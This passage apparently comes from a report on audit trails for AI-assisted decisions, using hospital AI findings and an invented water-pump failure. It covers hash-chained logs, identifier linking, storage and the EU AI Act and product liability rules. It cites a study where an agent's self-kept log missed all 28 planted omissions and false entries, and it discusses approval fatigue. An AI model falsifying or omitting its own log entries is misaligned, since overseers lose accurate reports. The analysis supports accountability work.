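A court may also hold the deletion against the hospital. American courts sometimes let jurors assume that destroyed evidence was unfavourable to whoever destroyed it, especially if the destruction was deliberate. In the humanities-grants case, the government escaped a penalty for lost Signal messages partly because nobody had proved that officials deleted them to hide evidence. A hospital that deleted all AI results on a fixed schedule could make a similar defence, but that defence would be much weaker if it deleted a result after a complaint, or if its emails showed that it set the schedule because of lawsuits.

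Patients and safety researchers would lose the most if hospitals discarded the AI findings that radiologists reject. Rejected findings that later proved correct could show which cancers doctors tend to dismiss and why. IHE also expects hospitals to use rejections as an early warning, because a rising number may mean that the scans have changed or that staff are using the software outside its intended purpose. Manufacturers and regulators may also want individual cases, with patients' identities removed. If the software was at fault, the hospital might need the record for a claim against the manufacturer.

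On balance, the mock-juror results are a poor reason to delete rejected findings, because deletion removes evidence that would help the doctor as well as evidence that would hurt her. But a hospital bears the legal risk of the findings it keeps, while much of the benefit goes to patients elsewhere, so hospitals that decide for themselves will probably keep fewer of them than would be useful.

### Guidance and practice

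Clear professional guidance on how long to keep a rejected AI finding is hard to find, and the technical standards do not specify a period. IHE has a separate code for images whose retention period has expired, but hospital policy or the law determines its length.

The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI system depends on hospitals sharing AI results. *Assess AI Ingest Specification Designed Document v3* (Bialecki, 2024) describes how the system receives these results along with radiologists' reports. It can accept DICOM structured reports based on IHE's AI Results profile. Comparing an AI result with a radiologist's report can reveal that the software and the radiologist disagreed. But hospitals send only the final version of the radiologist's report, which does not normally show whether she had seen the AI's finding when she reached her conclusion. The document covers how to send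 data but does not set rules for keeping it.

There is also little public evidence of what hospitals keep. IHE's profile for recording rejections dates only from June 2025 and is still being trialled, so most hospitals probably have no record of rejections for older scans. A hospital could check by taking a scan from last year on which a radiologist overruled the software and trying to retrieve the original mark, the software version and the display log from its archive.

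## An audit-trail design for AI assistants

A hospital that wants to retrieve an overruled AI finding may have to search three systems for the finding, the software version and the display log. Ojewale and colleagues propose that organisations record such facts in a single ledger as they arise. Their design covers a language model from training to daily use, but includes very little of what people do with its answers. With some additions, the water company could use the design to trace the pump's failure.

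### The events in the ledger

Small programs called emitters write the entries. Each attaches to a tool the organisation already uses, such as the software that trains the model or the service that answers users.

| Source | Events | What an entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Start and end of training, test results | Versions of the data and code, scores |
| Deployment | Release, change of users, change of settings | Instructions given to the model, settings for its answers |
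| Daily use | Request, response, safety alert, incident | Time, and a code calculated from the text |
| Managers | Approval, waiver, attestation | Who decided, why, for which version, on what conditions |

A waiver is permission to depart from a normal control. An attestation is a formal statement, for example that the company has a licence for its training data.

Every entry has the same core fields, including an event number, a time, the type of event, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. The identifiers link the entries, so an investigator who knows which deployment a customer used can list everything that happened to it, in order.

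In the mortgage scenario, the bank first retrieves the entries for its assistant from around the date of the complaint. They show what data the model was trained on, how it scored before release, which customers could use it, what instructions it was following and who approved them. The bank still has to read its other logs and interview staff to find out why this customer received unsuitable advice.

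In the hospital scenario, the vendor's entries show what kinds of medical notes the assistant was trained on and how often it left out follow-up actions in tests. The hospital's entries show when each unit began using a version and when someone changed a template. If late follow-ups became common soon after a template changed, the safety office has good reason to suspect the change. But Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the order of events does not establish a cause, and the hospital would still have to review patients' charts.

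Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a vendor that refuses to share its full log could instead publish a signed reference to an entry, along with a few harmless details such as the model version. The hospital could then check that the entry exists and that nobody has changed it, without seeing the rest.

The hospital's safety office wants to know how often doctors accepted drafts with few changes, but none of the design's proposed events records what a doctor did with a draft. Ojewale and colleagues say that a trail should link the model's outputs to the decisions they influence, but provide no field for this link.

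Other designs have the same gap. According to *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026), current monitoring standards organise records around model calls or agent actions and leave out the user's own assessment. *LLMography* (2026) points out that general provenance standards do not specify how to record accepted suggestions, rejected alternatives or a person's checks.

### What the software does

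Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source Python library to demonstrate the design. The library can record a training run, log requests to a working assistant, and prompt managers to enter approvals, waivers and attestations. All entries go into one text file, and a checking function looks for signs that someone has altered it.

For each exchange with the assistant, the library records the response time and a hash of the request and of the response. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing even one letter gives a different one. Nobody can practically turn the code back into a long text. The library can optionally save a short preview.

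Storing a hash of the assistant's answer without the text would not be enough for the water company. Fourteen months later, an investigator could use the hash to confirm that a saved copy of the answer was genuine, but if nobody had saved a copy, she could not find out what the assistant had recommended.

The library shows that the design can run, but there is little evidence of how well it would work in an organisation. Ojewale and colleagues provide example code and a short sample log. They call the extra load on a system modest but report no measurement, and no bank or hospital took part. Both scenarios are invented, so the trail unsurprisingly contains most of what their investigators need. The team's suggestions for future research include studying how auditors use such a trail and whether it changes people's behaviour.

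### The full record for the pump

The record below is invented. It combines the assistant's log, the work order and the report of the later failure.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Advice identifier | A-70412 | Assistant |
| Time shown | 4 March 2025, 09:14 | Assistant |
| User | Engineer E-118 | Company login |
| Question | Pump P-17 is leaking at the shaft. Which seal should I fit, type 1 or type 2? | Engineer |
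| Retrieved documents | Pump manual, revision 6, page 41; seal data sheet, 2023 edition | Assistant |
| Answer as displayed | Fit type 1. The manual lists it for this pump, and it tolerates small shaft movements better. | Assistant |
| Model and settings | ExampleModel 2.1, temperature 0.7, company instructions version 14 | Assistant |
| Work order | WO-3381, with advice identifier A-70412 | Maintenance system |
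| Action | Fitted type 1, 4 March 2025, 11:30 | Engineer |
| Stated reason | Followed the assistant after checking page 41 of the manual | Engineer, 11:42 the same day |
| Failure report | WO-5127, 6 May 2026: seal failed, water in motor, pump stopped. Earlier job: WO-3381 | Second engineer |

The answer's two claims may not be equally reliable. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing AI advice in industry, recommends separating retrieved documents, information from the user and the model's unsupported claims. Suppose the manual lists type 1 for this pump, but neither document mentions shaft movements. If the investigator finds that a misaligned shaft destroyed the seal, she most needs to examine the unsupported claim about shaft movements.

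The company has to save the answer as it appeared on the screen. An application may shorten the model's text or add a warning before displaying it, so a copy from the model's server could differ from what the engineer read.

When the reason is stated also matters. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that a reason written later may be accurate, but that readers cannot tell it from a rationalisation. This engineer gave hers twelve minutes after fitting the seal, when she had no failure to explain. The company could get better evidence of influence by also asking for her choice before she sees the advice.

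### From the failure back to the advice

With these fields in a database, the investigator can get from the broken pump to the assistant's answer with one query:

```
SELECT advice.shown_at, advice.question, advice.answer,
       jobs.part_fitted, jobs.reason
FROM failures
JOIN jobs ON jobs.number = failures.earlier_job
LEFT JOIN advice ON advice.id = jobs.advice_id
WHERE failures.number = 'WO-5127';
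```

The query starts with failure report WO-5127 and reads the number of the earlier job, WO-3381. It then opens that job, reads the advice identifier, A-70412, and retrieves the question and answer.

Each step depends on one field. If the second engineer did not record the earlier job, the investigator can search for the last seal replacement on pump P-17. That usually works because both work orders contain the pump's number.

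A missing advice identifier is a bigger problem. The query would still find the job, but the advice columns would be empty. This could mean that the engineer did not use the assistant, or that she used it and did not record it. The form should therefore require her to enter an identifier or tick "no AI advice", so that an empty field can only mean the form is unfinished.

The company can also run the search in the other direction, which may be more valuable than explaining one failure. Suppose the seal's manufacturer corrects its data sheet in June 2026. The company could find every answer that relied on the 2023 edition, then every job that cites one of those answers, and inspect those pumps before they fail.

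### Carrying an identifier or matching afterwards

The query is simple once the work order contains the identifier, but adding it is hard because the assistant and the maintenance system are separate products.

The engineer could copy the identifier by hand, but she will sometimes forget. Opening the assistant from inside the work order is more reliable, because the software then attaches the job number to everything she asks. But if she leaves the window open and asks about a different pump an hour later, the software will link that answer to the wrong job.

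Even a correct identifier shows only that she consulted the assistant about this job, so the record must also include what she did and why.

Without identifiers, an investigator has to match the two records by time and text. She might look for questions that the same engineer asked in the two hours before she closed the job, and check whether they mention the pump or the part. This can go wrong in several ways:

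- The engineer asked the day before, or closed the job at the end of the week, so the question falls outside the two hours.
- She asked from a colleague's account.
- She asked about another pump of the same model.
- Her question described the symptoms and the work order only named the part, so the texts have few words in common.

A longer period would catch more of the real links, but also more unrelated questions. Text matching worked very well in the humanities-grants case because Fox had copied whole sentences from ChatGPT. A work order with the entry "replaced seal" has much less text to match.

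Suppose the engineers close 1,000 jobs and use the assistant for 300 of them. The figures below are invented, but they illustrate the choice.

| Method | Correct links | Wrong links | Share of links that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 210 | 5 | 5 ÷ 215 = 2% |
| Matching | 240 | 70 | 70 ÷ 310 = 23% |

In this example, matching finds more of the jobs that involved AI, so it could be the better way to find pumps that need an inspection, since an unnecessary inspection does little harm. But almost a quarter of its links are wrong, which is too many for the company to rely on when deciding whether one engineer followed bad advice.

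The company can use both methods if it labels matched links as inferred. It can also test the matching on jobs that already have identifiers, although engineers who record an identifier may also write fuller descriptions, which would make the test too easy.

Matching is most useful soon after the job. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends routinely comparing an agent's log with a record that someone else keeps, checking each against the other. The water company could do something similar every evening. If an engineer asked the assistant about pump P-17 in the morning and ticked "no AI advice" in the afternoon, the system could ask her about it the next day, while she still remembers.

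An investigator may be unable to determine whether a person approved an AI's action when both the identifier and the approval log are missing. In one of Zhao's invented examples, an AI agent sends an email that needed a person's approval. The agent's log has no identifier for the email, and the approval log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its data. Zhao argues that the auditor should call the case undecidable, because a missing record of approval is not evidence that nobody approved.

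### Advice from unapproved tools

The engineer might also ask a chatbot on her own phone. The company then has no advice identifier, question or answer to match. West Midlands Police had a similar problem with unauthorised use of Copilot.

Network records might show that a company computer connected to a chatbot's website, but they would not normally contain the conversation. If she used her phone's own connection, the company would not have even a record of the connection.

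A tick beside "no AI advice" is therefore limited evidence. By Zhao's reasoning, one reliable log entry can contradict a claim, but supporting the claim requires a record that would have captured any exception. A question about pump P-17 in the company's log would cast serious doubt on the tick, but an empty log would not confirm it, because she could have used another tool.

Banning other tools does not fix this, and may make staff less willing to admit using them. The work order could instead have an option for "other AI tool" and a space to paste the answer. The company would have to trust the engineer to paste the complete answer. It would also have to avoid punishing honest entries, at least for ordinary jobs, or most people would tick "no AI advice".

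### What a hash chain protects

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone has changed the record since the failure. The library by Ojewale and colleagues uses a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry depends on the entry before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

Here record(i) is entry number i, h(i) is its hash, and H is SHA-256, a widely used standard for calculating hashes. The first entry has no previous hash, so the library uses the word "GENESIS" instead.

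Suppose entry 1 records the assistant's recommendation of type 1, entry 2 records the work order, and thousands more entries follow. After the pump fails, a manager changes "type 1" to "type 2" in entry 1 to make it look as if the engineer ignored the advice.

1. The checking function recalculates the hash of entry 1. It no longer matches the stored hash, so the function reports a problem.
2. The manager replaces the stored hash with the new one. Now entry 2 fails the check, because its hash depends on the old hash of entry 1.
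3. He would have to recalculate every later hash to hide the change.

A manager who controls the whole file can quickly rebuild the chain with a computer, because the method is public and needs no password. If the company sends the latest hash to an outside auditor every day, the rebuilt chain would not match the auditor's copy. Ojewale and colleagues mention outside time-stamping and digital signatures as ways to strengthen the chain, but the library's basic file relies on the chain alone.

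Another weakness of the basic chain is that if someone deletes the last 50 entries, the remaining entries still match one another. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can recalculate the chain to confirm that nobody has cut the log short, but for deletions at the end this is true only if someone outside has kept the hash of a deleted entry.

Even basic protection against log tampering is apparently rare for AI agents. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks log protection in four levels: none, entries that nobody can delete or reorder, hash chains, and digital signatures. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had any protection that would reveal tampering.

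A hash chain cannot show whether an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the engineer says she checked page 41 of the manual but never opened it, her claim goes into the chain like any other entry. The chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded.

Zhao cites a preprint that tested this with 28 deliberate omissions and false entries. A hash chain that an agent's own software kept about itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The water company already has one outside record, because its stores department records which seal it issued. An investigator can use that record to check the engineer's account of what she fitted, but only she can record her reasons.

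### Why replay cannot replace the stored answer

A company might prefer to store only the question and ask it again if something goes wrong. Replay works well for systems that follow fixed rules, such as the QRISK2 formula. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) tested a system that applies written rules to decide which actions to allow. Every decision could be worked out again from its record alone, which listed the rules that applied and the options the system rejected.

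An AI assistant is much less predictable. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) describes three causes in scientific software: a learned model may behave randomly, its output depends on its data, and its version can change independently of the system around it. Each could mislead the water company's investigator.

**Random sampling.** A language model usually chooses each word at random from a set of likely ones, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. Suppose the assistant recommends type 1 in 70% of runs. A single replay then has a 30% chance of recommending type 2, even though the engineer saw type 1. Asking the question 100 times would show that type 1 was the more likely answer, but not which answer she saw.

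**Changed documents.** If the manufacturer has corrected its data sheet since the repair, the assistant will now retrieve the new edition and may give better advice. The investigator could then wrongly conclude that the engineer ignored a good recommendation. To avoid this, the company has to keep the old edition and make the assistant use it.

The provider may have withdrawn ExampleModel 2.1. A newer model's answer is weak evidence about the old model's recommendations.

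The company therefore has to store the answer itself. If the old model is still available, replaying the request many times can also show whether the assistant gives the bad advice rarely or regularly. If it does so regularly, other pumps may have the wrong seal too.

### Storage

The text takes up very little space. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, each of whom has 40 exchanges a day with the assistant, and each exchange takes 10 kilobytes:

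5,000 × 40 × 10 kilobytes = 2,000,000 kilobytes, or about 2 gigabytes a day

That comes to 500 gigabytes over 250 working days, so ten years of records would fit on one large hard disk. Backups would multiply this, but legal retention periods are likely to matter more than the price of disks.

Retrieved documents could take up much more storage. If each of the 200,000 daily answers draws on five 1-megabyte documents and the company saves new copies every time, it stores about 1 terabyte a day. It can avoid this by saving each version of a document once and putting only its hash in the record.

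Searching the log is harder than storing it. At 200,000 exchanges a day, the log reaches a million entries within a week. Ojewale and colleagues warn that organisations will need software to summarise logs on this scale and pick out unusual events. The pump investigator can manage without such software if she has the identifier.

### Surveillance and sensitive content

A log of everything staff ask an assistant is a record of what they do not know. An engineer who asks a basic question about seals may worry that her manager will read it before her next appraisal. Logging could discourage useful questions, as *Barriers to AI Adoption* suggests, or lead staff to ask them on their personal phones.

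The best evidence on how staff react to record-keeping comes from *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use automated systems. Of these, 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed large amounts of data to meet performance targets and changed it back after the audit. However, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the change positive. The respondents came from an online panel and many had to describe other people's behaviour, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that evasion is common enough to plan for.

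Staff may also type customers' names, health details or the security arrangements of a pumping station into the assistant. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording as little personal or sensitive text as possible, and favoring facts about an exchange over its content. This conflicts with the investigator's need to see the answer that was displayed.

The company can reduce the conflict by keeping the text in a separate, encrypted store and only its hash in the chain. It can then delete a customer's details without breaking the chain, although it loses the text as evidence. It can also require two people to approve any search of the store and forbid managers from using it for appraisals. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging each export of records as an event, so that staff or their union could check who has been reading them.

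These rules help only if staff believe them. Chappidi and colleagues found that only 18% of respondents saw re-use of the data as a concern in their own organisations, even though organisations often kept the records for several purposes. A company that collects data to investigate accidents will be tempted to use it to measure productivity, and a court may order the company to hand over the data regardless of its promises.

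Logging according to the stakes would reduce the amount of material at risk. The company might keep full records for work on pumps and water treatment, and delete ordinary questions about emails and spreadsheets after a month. But the stakes are hard to judge in advance. A leaking seal is a routine job, and someone might reasonably have put it in the low-stakes category. Classifying by equipment is safer than classifying by how serious the problem seems on the day. Any question about a pump that supplies a hospital would then get a full record, even if it concerned a small leak.

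### Careless entries

The company can collect most of the record automatically, but the engineer has to write her reason herself. If the form requires a reason for every job, she may soon type "as advised" each time, and the field will contain no useful information.

Software cannot prevent this. Brandes tested an automatic check of decision records on 164 versions of three invented records, each with one deliberate defect. The check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim to be decided, the rule applied and the limits of the decision were all empty, because the fields existed. These results apply to one format and to deliberate errors, but it is easy to imagine the same weakness in a work order.

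Real forms have a similar problem. Brandes also examined 25 explanations that online platforms had filed under European law after restricting content. In 18, no written text explained why the content broke the rule. This count is approximate because a language model did the initial coding, which Brandes then checked.

Brandes's distinctions apply to the engineer's claim that she checked page 41. Software can confirm that she wrote something in the box, and a colleague can judge whether the entry is specific enough to be useful. To find out whether it is true, an investigator needs evidence from outside the record, such as a log showing that she opened the manual.

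A company will probably get better reasons by asking for fewer. It could require a reason only for important equipment, or when the engineer departs from the advice or the manual. A supervisor could read a small sample each month and discuss the vague ones with the people who wrote them. If half the entries are identical, the form is wasting time and the company should shorten it.

### International guidance on agents

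In May 2026, AI companies, government institutes and researchers met in Singapore to discuss AI safety. The resulting guidance on AI agents, published in July, includes auditability among its ten principles, meaning that authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did.

Under the guidance, developers should log the agent's inputs, tool use, outputs and what happened as a result. They should also log its reasoning, including plans it rejected and how retrieved documents influenced it. Organisations that deploy agents should protect these logs from tampering, and users should be able to inspect what an agent did for them. Much of this would improve the water company's record of the assistant's answer.

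The guidance covers human decisions mainly where a person supervises an agent. It describes systems in which an agent pauses before an important action and continues only after someone has made an explicit, recorded decision. It also discusses approval fatigue, in which people who see many such requests begin to approve them without looking. A log of approvals may then be little help in determining whether anyone considered the actions.

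If an engineer reads an AI assistant's answer and then fits a seal herself, these recommendations would not produce a record of her decision, because she is not approving an agent's action. The company would have to design its own way to record that decision in the work order.

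## European rules on keeping logs and on claims made years later

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, probably would not make the water company record its engineer's decision either. The Act will require logs from systems it classes as high-risk, and will require organisations to keep those logs for at least six months. A European law on defective products lets an injured person sue up to ten years after the product reached the market, or up to 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

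### What a high-risk system has to log

The Act has two groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. The second is AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts.

Article 12 sets the logging rule for both groups. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). These records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it once it is in use.

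The rule does not mention what a person does with the output. A hospital's software could probably comply by recording each scan, the result and the time, without recording whether the radiologist agreed.

Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a police watchlist. These logs must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use
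- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item reflects another rule in the Act, which generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This item is the only part of Article 12 that requires the log to record the people involved, and it covers only their identities. If police stopped the wrong man, an investigator would know whom to interview, but the log would not have to show what each person had concluded or why.

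*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work, because such logs miss unclear roles and weak oversight, which cause many serious failures. The Act's text gives this argument some support, since a deployer can hardly monitor a system in use without knowing how staff respond to it. The list of what biometric systems must log is evidence against it, because legislators explicitly required people to be recorded there and for no other kind of system. Unless a court or regulator decides otherwise, a provider that logs only the system's own events has a good case that it complies.

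The water company's assistant is probably not high-risk. The Act's high-risk category covers AI that serves as a safety component in the water supply, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, explains that AI intended only to assist users has no safety function.

### Who keeps the logs, and from when

Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (*Art. 19 AI Act*, as reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX). *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers.

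Six months is therefore a minimum, and it may be too short for some systems. Mistakes by software that looks for early cancer may take years to appear, so a regulator could reasonably decide that six months does not suit the software's purpose. But the Act does not set a longer period for such cases. It also does not require the log to be kept as long as the record of the resulting decision, whereas California's rule on police reports makes agencies keep the AI's first draft for as long as the report.

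Both duties apply only to logs under the organisation's own control, so neither the hospital nor the provider has to keep logs that only the other holds. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, points out that the software supplier, the cloud company and the maker of the underlying model may each hold part of the evidence. Companies that connect their own software to an AI service often log inputs and outputs but not the model version, the retrieved documents or the settings that shaped the result. A deployer could therefore keep all its logs for ten years and still be unable to explain a particular answer.

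None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the July amendment postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Systems | Logging duties start |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment also exempts systems that reach the market before these dates, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a type of system, so if a product was first sold in early 2028, the logging duties would not apply to a new copy that a hospital bought in 2030. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

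Two further changes could affect the logs. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where rules for particular products already give equal protection, and it can then limit the AI Act's logging duties for those products. Machinery moves to its own law, which the Commission must amend by August 2028 to reflect requirements including the provider's duty to keep logs. An AI safety component built into a pump would come under that law.

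### Harm that passes through a doctor's decision

The AI Act also requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. These are incidents or malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to harm such as death, serious injury or serious damage to property. The word "indirectly" matters because most AI advice can hurt someone only if a person acts on it.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes a case in which an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, leading a doctor to make a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision that harms the patient. The AI system's error still counts as a cause of the harm, even though the doctor made the decision. In another example, a lender refuses a loan because an AI system wrongly scored the applicant as unreliable.

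Under the draft, a malfunction is a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. To apply this test to the doctor, an investigator has to ask what she would have decided without the AI's analysis, and the logs that Article 12 requires contain little evidence about that.

The draft excludes harm that results from users' "unexpected errors". A provider might use this exclusion to argue that a competent doctor should have noticed the mistake. The argument is weak if the doctor trusted a plausible result, because the Act itself warns that people tend to rely too much on AI output, so such an error is hard to call unexpected. But the draft does not define the term, and the provider would have a stronger argument if the doctor had ignored an obvious warning on the screen.

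When AI is itself a medical device, as diagnostic imaging software normally is, the Act limits incident reports to breaches of fundamental rights. The misread scan in the medical example would therefore usually go to regulators under medical device law instead. A similar limit applies to AI in the water supply, because other laws already require reports of serious disruption there. In the draft's example of a water incident that the AI Act would still cover, a maintenance system delays pipe repairs in some neighbourhoods because it uses a variable linked to ethnicity.

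Reporting deadlines run from the day an organisation learns of the incident, so harm from old advice can still be reportable. Providers normally have 15 days, or 10 if someone died. Under the draft, deployers should tell the provider within 24 hours. A provider must also inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the search for causes, which under the draft includes changing log files. This protects logs after someone has noticed the harm, but does not prevent routine deletion years earlier.

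The guidance is still a draft, as far as public sources show. The law firm Latham & Watkins reported that the Commission would take comments until 7 November 2025 and then publish a final version, which it expected to apply from August 2026. According to *Article 73*, the reporting duty formally began on 2 August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so probably no provider has to report yet.

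### Claims for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, gives an injured person a right to compensation for harm from defective products, expressly including software. The AI Act gives no such right. Under the Directive, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless.

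The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, and that the law also covers software supplied over the internet. However, information such as the contents of an e-book is not a product. A chatbot program that produces a wrong answer is probably a product that can be defective, although its provider might argue that the answer is only information. Courts have not yet decided this question.

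Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), or damage to property or data. The water company could not claim for its motor, because it is a company and used the motor only for business. A rejected job applicant could not claim for not getting the job, because that is not one of these kinds of damage.

The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. The old law covers products released before 9 December, so the original wording seems to have left products released on that day under neither law. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in November, still used the uncorrected date. It also notes that the old and new rules will run side by side, so an investigator needs a product's release date to know which rules apply.

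EU states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. According to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had done so by June 2026. Ten other states had published drafts: Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia, Lithuania, Croatia, the Netherlands, Denmark, Poland and Sweden. More states may have adopted laws since then. Delays matter because a person normally cannot sue a private company on the basis of a directive alone.

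The UK is not bound by the directive. Its Law Commission proposed similar treatment for software in October 2026, but the government had not changed the law.

### A missed cancer, from the scan to the last day for a claim

In this invented case, a hospital uses ExampleLung 5, software that marks possible tumours on chest scans. A radiologist reports that a man's lungs are clear. Years later the man has lung cancer, and an expert finds an early tumour on the old scan. The example assumes that the AI Act's logging duties apply in full and that keeping logs for six months suits the software's purpose.

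| Date | Event | Provider's evidence | Hospital's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2028 | ExampleLung 5 reaches the EU market | The model, test results and technical documents | None |
| 5 March 2029 | The software checks the scan, and the radiologist reports clear lungs | The same, plus any logs it receives | The scan, the report, the AI result and the display log |
| 5 September 2029 | Both organisations delete their logs and the AI result | The model and documents | The scan and the report |
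| 10 May 2034 | Doctors find the cancer | The documents, and perhaps the old model | The scan and the report, if the patient's file survives |
| 1 October 2034 | The man learns of the old tumour and has good reason to suspect the software | The same | The same |
| 1 October 2037 | His three years to sue run out | | |
| 1 September 2038 | The ten-year limit on claims for this product ends | | |

The logs disappeared four years and eight months before anyone found the cancer, and eight years before the man's last day to sue. The faulty QRISK2 scores also went undetected for years.

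The three-year period starts when the man knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The ten-year period starts when the product reaches the market, whatever the date of the scan. If ExampleLung 5 had still been in use at the hospital in August 2038 and had misread a patient's scan that month, the patient would have had only a few days before the ten years ended.

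The ten-year limit has an exception for injuries that are slow to appear. If the man's cancer had stayed hidden until 2040, he might have had until 1 September 2053, 25 years after the release, to sue. By then the logs would have been gone for almost 24 years. He would have to show that the injury's slow development had prevented him from suing within the first ten years, and a court would have to accept that a missed tumour counts as a slow-appearing injury.

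Substantially modifying the software starts a new ten-year period. If the provider had substantially modified the hospital's version in January 2029, the limit would move to January 2039. The version number in the log can therefore determine whether a claim is still possible.

The AI Act requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation longer than its logs, for ten years after the system's release, which matches the usual limit for claims. This documentation describes how the software works in general, so it doesn't record whether the software marked the tumour on this man's scan.

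The answer determines whom he should sue. If the software marked nothing, he may have a claim against the provider. If it marked the tumour and the radiologist rejected the mark, the software worked, and his claim is against the hospital or the doctor. Rerunning the software on the saved scan might show what it marked, but not whether the mark appeared on the radiologist's screen.

### What a court may presume when the logs are gone

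The directive helps claimants who have no access to a provider's systems. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the provider does not disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.

A log that the provider lawfully deleted in 2029 is not at its disposal in 2034. Read literally, the presumption would not apply.

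| Situation | What the court must presume |
|---|---|
| The provider has the log and does not disclose it | That the product was defective |
| The software never had the logging that the law requires | Probably that the product was defective |
| The provider deleted the log after six months | Nothing, on that ground alone |
| The claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving his case, and shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

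The second row depends on a rule about products that break mandatory safety requirements. The directive's preamble gives missing logging equipment as an example of such a breach. A provider that never built a log may therefore be worse off than one that built a log and deleted its entries every six months.

The last row is the man's best option. The directive mentions technical complexity "in particular" as a source of difficulty. That wording leaves room for other sources, so his lawyer could argue that the missing logs also count. He would still have to show that a defect was likely. One missed tumour is not enough, because even good software misses some, but the expert's opinion and a record of similar misses at other hospitals might be enough.

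If the patient establishes a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage. A defect that hides tumours, for example, typically leads to late cancer diagnoses. The provider can try to rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that the radiologist never looked at the software's result. If the radiologist's own mistake only added to the harm, the provider remains fully liable to the patient.

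Because of the presumption, the provider has to prove that the software made no difference, rather than the man having to prove that it influenced the radiologist. A missing decision record therefore hurts the provider's case. The provider's best evidence would have been a first opinion or a display log at the hospital. A provider that expects such claims has a good reason to keep its own logs for longer than six months and to ask hospitals to do the same.

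The directive places the duty to disclose on the defendant. If the man sues only the provider, the hospital is a third party, and he needs national law or his right to see his own medical data to get its records. National law also governs any claim that the hospital or doctor was negligent. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order deployers of high-risk AI to disclose evidence, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October EU lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

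### Why organisations cannot simply keep everything

Organisations may not be able to solve this problem by keeping every log for 25 years, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets them keep data that identify people only for as long as they need them for a stated purpose. Both the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive leave the GDPR in force, and Article 19 of the AI Act even allows data-protection law to override the six-month minimum for keeping logs.

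Limiting how long organisations can keep logs protects people from harm. A biometric log has to include the image that led to a match, so if the system mistakes a passer-by for a wanted person, her face goes into the log. She has good reason to want the image deleted, although it may also be her best evidence that the police stopped her by mistake. A hospital's logs show patients' illnesses and what its doctors did minute by minute. The longer the hospital keeps them, the greater the risk that someone will misuse or steal them.

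The GDPR makes exceptions for legal claims. For example, a person's right to have data erased does not apply to data that an organisation needs to bring or defend a claim. This is a strong reason to keep the file of a patient who has complained, but a much weaker one for keeping everything about millions of patients, nearly all of whom will never sue.

A deployer still has considerable freedom within both sets of rules. The hospital could do the following:

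- **Keep facts about the software longest.** Version numbers, settings, release dates and test results mostly identify nobody, so the GDPR hardly restricts them. The hospital could keep them for 25 years and ask the provider to preserve each old version for as long.
- **Put the AI result in the patient's file.** National rules often require hospitals to keep these files for many years. The stored result should be the one the radiologist saw, because running the software again may give a different one. A single line can record when it appeared and what she decided, and the hospital can then delete the detailed log of her clicks.
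- **Set periods by the kind of harm.** A missed tumour may take ten years to appear, while a rejected job applicant usually knows within weeks. An employer would find it hard to justify keeping every rejected applicant's data for as long as a hospital keeps scans.
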